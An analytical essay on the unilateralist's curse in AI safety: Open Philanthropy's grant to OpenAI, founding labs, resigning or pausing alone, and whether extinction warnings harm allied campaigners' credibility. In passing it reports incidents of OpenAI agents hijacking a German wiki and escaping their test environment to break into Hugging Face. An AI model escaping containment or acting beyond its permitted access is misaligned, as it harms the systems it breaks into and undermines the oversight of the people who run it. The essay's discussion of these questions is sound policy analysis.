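In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years, and Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. *OpenAI general support* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) justifies the grant more by the partnership than by what the money would pay for. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI might have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk, and Karnofsky would be on its board to argue for safety research.

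Critics thought the funder had given OpenAI more than the $30 million. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, noted that the grant was only about 3% of the billion dollars that OpenAI's backers had pledged, and inferred that OpenAI was mainly getting an endorsement. Donors would later see the best-known funder of AI safety supporting the lab, hear no objection from other groups that relied on the same funder, and conclude that the experts agreed. If Hoffman was right, the grant made other people's errors less independent, because those people would be copying the funder's judgment.

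A reader replied that far less than the pledged billion might be in the bank, so Open Philanthropy's money could have mattered more than Hoffman assumed. Hoffman answered that this would make things worse, because Open Philanthropy would then have helped expand an organisation that he thought was increasing the danger.

People still dispute how much difference the grant made to OpenAI. After reviewing messages from 2016 and speaking to Karnofsky, a commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* was effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant, and thought it more likely that it would have raised its next round sooner. Another commenter compared cutting-edge research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each, with perhaps a 1% chance of a spectacular result each time. On those figures, 30 extra draws raise the chance of success by 26 percentage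 points for a lab with no other money, but by only about one point for a lab that can already afford 300.

Defenders of the grant say the curse doesn't apply because hardly anyone else could have bought the seat, so Open Philanthropy was almost alone in being able to act. This is a fair reply about the seat. Plenty of others could have provided the money, but if they would have done so anyway, Open Philanthropy's share made little difference. Only Open Philanthropy could have given its endorsement, and the value of that endorsement depended on who gave it. Neither the seat, the money nor the endorsement looks much like a unilateralist situation.

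The decision may still have been unsound, but Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI are a better reason to doubt it than the curse is. Open Philanthropy consulted other safety organisations, AI labs and its own technical advisers before deciding. It also disclosed that two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

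The seat gave Karnofsky a share of formal power, as he was one of four board members OpenAI listed after Musk left in 2018. The commenter who had reviewed the messages said that Karnofsky kept safety on the agenda, but that it is hard to establish what a director has changed. The board's formal power also had limits. In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left, the board dismissed Altman, but he was back within five days because most of the staff had threatened to quit.

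### Would others have built it anyway?

Founders usually reply that the field would have grown without them. The evidence supports this for OpenAI, at least in the long run. Sutskever estimated in 2017 that one of Google's research groups had about 100,000 specialised chips for training AI, while OpenAI had 600.

Without OpenAI, the field might have grown more slowly. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff "massive counteroffers", and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wrote that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped" by DeepMind. People from OpenAI went on to found at least four more labs. Even if OpenAI's founders were right that nobody could stop AI, they may have brought it forward by years.

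A careful lab may also improve how others behave. Soon after Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied the development of more powerful models to safety measures, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones. Governments were asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic can't take all the credit. Senior people at the labs have more recently helped to make a slowdown respectable. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a petition for slower development with signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and reports that Altman had raised the matter with White House officials. This is some evidence that founders mean what they say, since people who only wanted to win would have little reason to ask for rules that bind everyone. But the signatories also acknowledged that competition was too intense for any one lab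 to slow down by itself, and each new lab adds to that competition. (Whether a lab should halt alone anyway is the subject of the next section.)

A new lab makes the world safer only if it changes its rivals' behaviour or takes their place. Suppose an existing lab has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a more careful founder starts another with a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster rises to 14.5%. To keep it at 10%, the new lab would have to bring the older one's risk down to about 5.3%. A lab that is safer than its rivals may also still be unsafe. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes one man's view that Anthropic is "trying its best", but that there is still no plan for keeping a system far more capable than people aligned with human goals.

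The last reply is that careful people who refuse to found labs leave the field to careless ones. This depends on the careful people staying careful. OpenAI's original advantage was supposed to be its freedom from financial pressure, and in 2015 it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of its billion dollars over the next few years. By early 2017 its leaders had decided they would need billions. That July, Sutskever's list of what it would take to build AGI safely included having the best results every year and an overwhelming hardware advantage. OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019.

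Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", as Lawfare reports. Another safety researcher who left some months later warned that even if one lab wants to be responsible, others can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to speed up. Leike joined Anthropic. His move is a point in favour of having a second lab, because a researcher who loses an argument about safety can take his skills to a competitor. It also shows that a worried person can join another lab instead of founding one or leaving the field to others.

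## Is it a mistake to quit or to halt development alone?

The unilateralist's curse is a poor reason to think that quitting an AI lab, or halting a lab's work alone, is a mistake, though either may be a mistake for other reasons. The curse applies when one actor can decide the outcome for everyone, as when a scientist publishes a secret or a country vetoes a UN resolution. A lab that stops training new models doesn't stop other labs from training theirs.

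### Why a lone halt isn't a veto

When one lab halts development, the others can carry on, so a lone halt resembles cutting carbon emissions, where the usual problem is free-riding. We should therefore expect too few lone halts rather than too many. A lone halt would be a spoiler case if it ended progress across the whole field, because the most pessimistic lab would then decide for all the others.

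The curse applies more naturally to continuing development than to halting it. With five naive labs and a system worth −1, the risk that at least one releases it is 58%. If one lab halts, the risk falls to 50%, and if a second joins it, to 40%. Each halt lowers the risk by more than the one before, and the last removes the remaining 16%. So a lone halt does some good, but it does much more if others follow.

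Halting alone reduces risk least when the lab that halts is the most careful one. If one of the five labs makes errors half as large as the others', it would release the harmful system only about 2% of the time, and its halt would lower the overall risk from 51% to 50%. The lab's safety research could easily be worth more than that reduction.

The curse returns if each lab promises to halt only when all the others do. Any lab can then block the pause by refusing, so the lab most optimistic about AI decides whether it happens. If each of five labs independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, there is only a 33% chance that all five agree.

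An employee who quits has even less power to stop the work, because the company can usually hire someone else. The employee's public statements may matter more than the lost labour.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He thought that many people at OpenAI didn't grasp the stakes, and that people at Anthropic did but were racing anyway because they thought nobody else would act responsibly.

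One resignation over a danger is a poor guide to what the staff think, because the person who resigns is likely to be more worried than most colleagues. If 1,000 employees' estimates of the danger follow a bell curve, the highest is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean.

But Coxon made a claim about his colleagues' beliefs, which they could confirm or deny. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on supervising advanced AI, also backed Coxon's account, as LBC reports in *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026). These replies are better evidence of opinion inside Anthropic than the resignation, because they came from people who had decided to stay.

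Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, but he feared that the pressure to win would make it do so. He also told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction. He left Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares vested. He therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, which makes him a more believable witness but doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

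The thread drew more than 125 million views, but a view count doesn't show whether it changed people's minds, and other news was pushing public opinion the same way. Days earlier, LBC notes, Reuters had revealed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* links the alarm that September to such incidents and to warnings from many insiders. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI soon called for regulation to slow the training of new models, but the American and Chinese governments refused to impose it.

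Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks quitting a major lab while raising the alarm obviously works. In Coxon's case it clearly won attention, but it is much harder to tell whether it moved lawmakers.

### Scott Alexander's case against stopping alone

The blogger Scott Alexander argued against this approach that autumn in his essay "Against SURA". SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Under his definition, which Mowshowitz quotes, companies that take the danger seriously must stop, whether or not the race would continue without them. Their worried employees should quit, even if they work on safety and think their company is better than its rivals. Countries that take the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if other countries don't.

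Alexander supports a mutual pause. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he had already mocked people who respond to a proposal for one by attacking a unilateral pause, in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. His first choice is an agreed global pause, which he calls Plan A. *Introducing Plan A*, on the same blog, describes a version in which the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, know where all the existing ones are, and audit each other's data centres, so that neither would have to trust the other.

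But he thinks a global pause probably won't happen, and that many of the good outcomes still open to humanity depend on what he calls Plan C. Under this plan, the companies that worry most about alignment build a lead over the rest. When AI is about to become truly dangerous, these companies pause, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before less careful companies catch up. If the careful companies have stopped and their worried employees have left, nobody can carry out Plan C.

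In an earlier online debate titled *AI pause will likely backfire*, one participant called a lone halt "not credible" and thought it would favour the least responsible developers. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, separates progress on safety from the ability to restrain AI development. A safety researcher who resigns in protest may strengthen that ability but slow progress on safety.

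The value of this trade depends heavily on how likely Plan C is to succeed. Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and would give humanity a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Without a pause, that chance is 70%, which is roughly what Alexander's overall estimate of a 25% risk implies. If a careful lab's halt would lower the 70% to 68%, halting is worthwhile only if it makes a global pause at least about 7 percentage points more likely. For someone who thinks the chance without a pause is 20%, and that a halt would lower it to 18%, an increase of just over 2 points is enough.

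People who disagree about SURA may therefore agree about how much attention a resignation attracts. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alexander gives a really good version of Plan C at least a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, finds it "extremely wild" to think that one side could solve alignment with a 6 to 12 month lead. If Habryka is right, the careful labs lose little by stopping.

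### Does each departure weaken a careful lab?

Mowshowitz accepts that Plan C would suffer if everyone followed SURA in full. But he doubts that each extra resignation or halt does harm. He expects moderate versions of SURA to help even Plan C on balance, though he is unsure.

If 200 of a lab's 1,000 employees are very worried about extinction, one of them resigning hardly changes the balance of opinion. But if 100 of them leave, the worried share falls from 20% to 11%, and the lab's decisions may become more optimistic. A person considering whether to quit should therefore ask how many others are likely to leave too.

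The person's job also matters. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so if his departure slowed anything, it was probably the work he thought dangerous. Alexander's objection is much stronger when the person leaving is one of the few who know how to test a model for hidden goals.

Staying at a lab can also change people. The online essay *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argues that some people at the labs sincerely want to help humanity, while others want status and have persuaded themselves that they must build the technology first. According to the essay, the sincere ones pick up the others' reluctance to support a halt because they belong to the same communities. If so, someone who stays to argue for caution may gradually stop arguing for it.

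Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, goes much further than Mowshowitz. Interviewed by Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers”*, she says nobody who works at Anthropic can be serious about safety. That seems too strong, since Hubinger helped confirm Coxon's account from inside the company. Alexander fears that views like Elmore's are becoming the consensus among people worried about AI. Mowshowitz replies that even a weak version of SURA is a minority position.

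Mowshowitz also objects on moral grounds. He thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that "someone else will do it otherwise" isn't one. The curse is irrelevant to someone who thinks the work is wrong in itself, because the curse concerns mistaken estimates of consequences. But most people in this debate, including Mowshowitz, do care about consequences, so they still have to consider what happens if a more reckless lab builds the technology first.

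### A pause that can end

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026), a safety researcher, argues that Alexander attacked the weakest kind of halt. Irving proposes that a leading lab announce that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. The lab would define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating one definition for the whole industry. It would move people to alignment research and product work rather than dismiss them. If other labs didn't follow, it would resume training.

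This addresses much of the fear about Plan C, because the careful lab keeps its staff and its loss is limited. A lab that is six months ahead and pauses for three still has half its lead, assuming its rivals continue at the same speed.

But rivals who know that the pause will end may simply wait. The lab also has to judge whether they have paused, which could be difficult if one competitor delays a large training run and another only says it is being careful. Irving points out that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence. He uses this to argue against the idea that it is easier to get a company to promise to pause if others do than to get it to pause. But it is also a problem for his own plan, because executives under commercial pressure will be tempted to read unclear evidence as a reason to resume.

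A lab may also be able to pause only once. If investors accept three months of lost progress this year but refuse the next request, the lab will have used its one pause before its models became most dangerous. But a pause that leads to an agreement is more valuable if it comes early.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, applies similar reasoning to countries. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so the United States can't do this alone.

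ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese labs would slow down somewhat if American labs did, contrary to the usual objection that China would carry on at the same speed and take the lead. Chinese labs learn from the outputs of American models and copy methods that others have already paid to test, so a US slowdown would leave them with less to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American labs.

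ChinaTalk examined limits on American labs' computing power and methods, and delays in releasing models, but not a complete halt. Its conclusion also supports a national slowdown more than it supports a halt by one company, because Chinese developers could still follow OpenAI and Google if Anthropic stopped.

### Who counts as careful?

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C, the idea that a few trustworthy companies should race ahead on everyone's behalf. He compares it with openly nationalist calls for America to dominate AI. The tone is different, he argues, but in both cases people decide that they are the good guys and must build dangerous technology before the bad guys do. He prefers a rule that would still work if everyone followed it, and Plan C fails that test because rival labs and countries can each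 justify racing in the same way.

The curse does support stopping under Plan C, where someone has to decide that an extremely powerful system is safe enough to release while competitors are close behind. If several companies each think they are the careful one, the first to release is likely to be the one with the highest opinion of its own safety work. Like the would-be founders of new labs, that company may be safer than average, but probably by less than it believes.

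Alexander replied that he had never opposed bargaining. His first choice is a global pause, and his second is a pause agreed among the most careful companies. He rejects pressuring the better side to surrender if bargaining fails. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes his comparisons: he thinks both American parties are bad but supports the Democrats as the lesser evil, and he wouldn't ask Ukrainians to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil.

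Pace thinks these comparisons make the careful company look too harmless. He imagines drug cartels arming to overthrow the Mexican government, while a militia prepares to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. A government that defeated one of these groups wouldn't reward the other. In another example, an AI safety company starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than a competitor's.

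The two sets of analogies differ on whether it would be safe for the better side to win. An election has one winner, so a good candidate who withdraws hands power to a worse one, and a good candidate who wins keeps the worse one out. A careful lab that builds dangerous AI first doesn't automatically stop anyone else from building it. Alexander's comparisons work only if the careful lab can make its own system safe and also use its lead to protect people from other labs' systems. In the doomsday device analogy, Pace assumes that the lab can't even make its own system safe.

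### What the labs have done

Anthropic used to say it would stop development, even if no other company did, if it couldn't make its models safe enough. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, listed this among his reasons for doubting its commitment to safety. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, answered with a list of costly decisions, including the delay in releasing Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that they were costly, but thinks that in several cases Anthropic had little choice.

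The following month, protesters asked the labs to promise to stop if every other major lab did. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026) reports that Anthropic had expressed interest, but that its new policy contained no explicit promise. In a January interview that Shapira replays in *Special Report*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined.

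If other leaders feel the same way, they already agree that a pause would be good but need assurance that everyone else will stop. A lab that pauses first could help to provide it. Some people in the industry seem to want that assurance. Ruxandra Teslo, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Being Against Handoverism*, told a reporter that some of the people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. But "every company and country" is a demanding condition, and someone who never expects it to be met can agree to it without giving anything up. Gary Marcus, in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, similarly suspects that Anthropic wants people to discuss the option of a pause that it is unlikely ever to take.

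OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026, which shows that a lab can do so without waiting for its rivals. These limited pauses don't show what would happen if a lab stopped all its most advanced training. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) predicts that even a temporary stop would frighten investors and that the industry would struggle to restart. The limited pauses had no such effect. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that by November both companies had released new leading models and Anthropic was selling its shares to the public.

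Amodei still opposes a full pause. In an essay published on 30 November, which Lifland quotes, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which is a much stricter condition than doubting whether Anthropic can do so in the time available.

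Labs are also starting to let outsiders see more of their work. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has agreed to at least some form of embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside the company. If such experts could confirm whether labs had stopped training, a lab that stopped would leave its rivals less excuse for continuing and could more easily tell whether they had stopped too.

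## Does uncoordinated campaigning about extinction risk harm others' credibility?

Campaigners who warn about extinction without consulting anyone can damage the credibility of others who worry about AI. There is little evidence that bold claims have done this on a large scale, though nobody seems to have measured it directly. Experiments on other causes suggest that a group with radical aims mostly affects its own standing. Violence is more dangerous to the wider field, because opponents can blame it on everyone who shares the attacker's fears.

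### How campaigners come to share a reputation

Many legislators and voters can't tell apart the organisations that work on AI risk. A legislator who hears one campaigner say that AI will kill everyone may take this as the view of the whole field, including researchers who put the risk at 5%. Those researchers may then struggle to get a hearing for a modest proposal, such as making companies report accidents. A careful campaign can instead make the legislator more willing to meet the next group.

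The unilateralist's curse applies if audiences mainly remember the boldest speaker. Suppose ten groups with the same aim each decide how strong a warning to give, and their errors follow a bell curve centered on the right strength. If the public hears only the strongest warning, that warning will be 1.54 standard deviations too strong on average. If the public forms its impression from all ten, most of the errors cancel out.

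Campaigning differs from the basic model in several ways. One scientist can permanently reveal a secret, but a field's reputation depends on the cumulative effect of many campaigns. If each careless claim removes 3% of the trust the field has left, one claim hardly matters, but twenty leave it with 54% of its original trust. Some of the damage is reversible, since campaigners can correct their mistakes and other groups can disown them. The speaker also matters, because the same warning may carry more weight from a famous scientist than from a stranger.

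A failed prediction is probably the easiest way to lose trust. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that AI forecasters know what they are talking about. If they do, their predictions come true 80% of the time, and if they don't, 20% of the time. A single failure should lower the legislator's confidence to 20%. If the legislator lumps all forecasters together, those who never made the prediction lose as much trust as the one who did.

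The warning "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" doesn't include a date, so humanity's survival until someone builds it doesn't count against it. But without a date, a sceptical listener has little to check. Jacob Coxon's warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" does include one. If the decade ends safely, many people will remember his warning as a false alarm, even though he only said "could".

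### From private research to public campaigns

For years, most people working on AI safety avoided publicity. Transformer reports that they preferred to talk to researchers, executives and the officials they could reach directly, partly because they feared that public attention would set off a race to build the technology. That changed in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. The table shows four of the best-known public statements since then.

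| Statement | What it called for | Who signed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and tens of thousands of others |
| Statement on AI risk, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
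| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Scientists, politicians, religious leaders and celebrities, followed by many members of the public |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Tools that would let the world slow AI development if it needed to | More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies at its launch |

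Other campaigners went further. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that he expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a too-powerful AI under present conditions. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI organised legal protests, while a separate group with a similar name, StopAI, used civil disobedience.

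A backlash began soon after the first two statements. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people assess risks in public debate, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive. A week later, the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a British House of Lords committee also thought that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, although it accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

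These reactions show that extinction warnings put off some influential people. But they don't show that the boldest campaigners were responsible, because the critics objected to talk of extinction in general, and the heads of three leading AI companies had just signed a statement about it.

### Do extinction warnings distract from other harms?

People who study the harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and fake pornography, have often complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from their work. If they are right, one group's campaign would harm another group with different priorities.

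Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated possible effects of AI.

Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment. It did not consistently make them less concerned about present harms, which they still considered more likely than catastrophe. The main exception was in the second experiment, where these readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number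 of tests, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment.

This is good evidence that a reader can worry about both at once. It is weaker evidence about governments and funders, who have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, makes the same distinction and leaves open whether extinction warnings distort institutions' agendas. The experiments also didn't measure whether participants trusted the people giving the warnings, so they don't settle whether some campaigners' warnings harm others' credibility.

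*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions another part of the complaint, that talk of extinction drives hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

### Do radical groups hurt moderate ones?

Sociologists call the radical part of a movement its *radical flank*. A radical flank could hurt moderate groups through guilt by association, or help them by making them look reasonable by comparison.

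Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, found that a radical group slightly increased support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two experiments with 2,772 participants in total. In the first, people read about an animal rights group that either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, poured blood over meat lorries and sometimes advocated violence. The group's aims also varied, from better conditions on farms to a complete end to eating animals. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. The other experiment did the same with climate groups.

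Support for the moderate group was higher when the first group had used radical tactics. It rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a longer scale in the climate experiment. Both increases are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. The tactics had no detectable effect on support for the wider cause.

Radical aims, unlike radical tactics, had no detectable effect on support for the moderate group, but they reduced support for the group that held them. In the animal rights experiment, they lowered that group's support from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the drop that radical tactics caused.

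AI campaigners who say that everyone will die, or who want to ban superintelligence, have a radical message but usually use conventional tactics. If the result carries over to AI, they risk their own popularity more than anyone else's.

This effect may not carry over completely to AI campaigning. The participants read about two clearly separate groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast easy to notice. Simpson and colleagues warn that people might merge the two groups in their minds if more time passed, and that opponents could turn the benefit into harm by convincing the public that the groups were really one. The experiments also measured support for a group rather than belief in its forecasts. Someone could like a moderate AI group and still conclude that the entire field exaggerates.

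Evidence from real protests is similar but more mixed. After Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway in 2022, public support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. But there were signs of polarisation, with people who felt little connection to moderate climate groups becoming less supportive of climate policies. Anthropocene Magazine (2025) reports experiments in which extreme protests made people like the protesters less but worry about climate change more.

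### Disruption and violence

In 2025 StopAI members blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco office, and other campaigners went on hunger strike outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That November, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from someone previously linked to StopAI. StopAI said it remained committed to non-violence.

A much more serious attack followed on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, and the authorities reported finding a manifesto that warned of humanity's extinction. (Two days later police arrested two other people over a shooting near the house, but they reportedly had no connection to him.)

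The suspect's link to organised campaigning was slight. According to PauseAI, he had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence (Fortune, 2026). Some commentators still described him as a "PauseAI activist", according to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that both groups faced questions about the attack, condemned it and denied that he had ever been a member.

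The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asking the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" in discussions of AI. That could extend the blame to anyone who describes the danger in strong terms, including people with no connection to either group. It is a real-world example of the guilt by association that the experiments didn't find.

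The attack doesn't seem to have made the subject disreputable for long. Within four months, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a public letter about losing control of the technology. But other events made the danger look more real during those months, so campaigners might have gained more support without the attack.

Other groups can limit such damage by making their disagreement clear. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gained support when they actively distanced themselves from radical ones. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, distanced itself from John Sherman, a campaigner it had hired to engage the public. A little over two weeks after it hired him, clips surfaced in which he called burning down labs the "proper reaction" to the AI race. The center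 parted ways with him and said publicly that such statements didn't reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted his words and had meant that people would want to shut the technology down.

Disowning someone's honest forecast just because it sounds extreme is harder to justify than disowning violence. Researchers who privately think the forecast is plausible mislead the public about what experts believe if they distance themselves from it to look moderate.

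### What persuades people?

Extinction is a weaker subject for a mass campaign than jobs or children. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI, four at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction came last overall.

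Some of the researchers work for campaign groups, so they had a practical interest in finding out what works. Their method only ranks messages against each other, so a message that comes last may still persuade people. The test also didn't show that such a message discredited the others. The study does suggest that groups concerned about extinction can't assume that louder warnings will win public support. Trippenbach and colleagues add that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the two statements of 2023.

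Polls show a similar gap between agreeing with a warning and acting on it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 American voters in May and June 2026. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues.

A direct argument can still change minds, particularly among newcomers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey taken before and after Soares spoke about his book at Harvard. The 89 people who answered both times estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from around 50% to around 70%. Of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten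 self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the speaker was one of the study's authors. Two experts changing their minds is also very weak evidence. But researchers could usefully test whether bold claims persuade newcomers while losing the support of specialists. The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put a similar risk at 5%, so the claim that "everyone dies" is far from the typical expert view.

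The source of a warning also affects whether people believe it. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports how small groups of liberals and conservatives reacted to scripts about AI risk, which the research firm Engagious tested in July and August 2026. The first script relied on warnings from Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second replaced those warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Participants became much more willing to believe in catastrophic risks, and many were horrified.

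These were focus groups rather than a randomised experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, most participants hadn't heard of the incident before, so it is less likely that the news had already changed their minds. The result suggests that some people who dismissed the warnings were still open to them but wanted an example.

### Speaking together in "Pacing the Frontier"

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in late July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures a day after its release. The letter warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

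The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people with quite different opinions could sign it. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, described a "deadly race" and thought survival depended on coordinating to slow down. Another OpenAI employee signed despite opposing a halt. Mowshowitz thinks it also helped that the letter said "pacing" instead of "pause" and didn't spell out how bad the outcome could be.

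Signing a joint letter reduced the usual problem of the boldest person speaking for the whole field. The public instead heard a claim that more than a thousand people were prepared to defend. The signatories came from rival companies and included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which made it harder to dismiss the letter as one company's marketing. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

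However, an early count found that about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division had signed the letter, ranging from 9.8% at Anthropic to 1.9% at Google. The others may have disagreed, not seen the letter, or wanted to avoid attention at work. The signatures show that the concern was common at senior levels, but not that most employees shared it.

The careful wording also had a drawback, because readers can't tell from the letter how many of its 1,224 signatories fear extinction. Soares objected that the letter was "softpedaling". He thought "address emerging risks" would make readers think of today's security failures, while some signatories were thinking of machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous but thinks this was the right choice, because blunter language would have lost signatures.

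A joint statement can become even vaguer if every organisation has to approve the text. This is a spoiler case, in which the most cautious member decides what the group can say. If ten organisations each have an independent 20% chance of refusing to mention extinction, there is an 89% chance that at least one will refuse, so the statement will probably leave extinction out even if most of the group wants it in. "Pacing the Frontier" avoided this because employees who disliked the text could choose not to sign.

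Around ten organisations, most of which had already called publicly for limits on dangerous AI, sent a joint submission to an international consultation. It named no specific risks, because they worried that officials who disagreed about one would ignore the rest. They had invited another organisation to sign, but after two weeks of hesitation it declined and sent its own submission, which named the risks.

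### What caution costs

The strongest reason for restraint is that expert credibility takes years to build and is easy to lose. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy whom Transformer interviewed, considers it one of the AI safety field's main assets, along with the public's vague support for regulation. He worries that a badly run popular movement could ruin both, and that a movement that tries to address everyone's complaints about AI would drop the issue of extinction risk.

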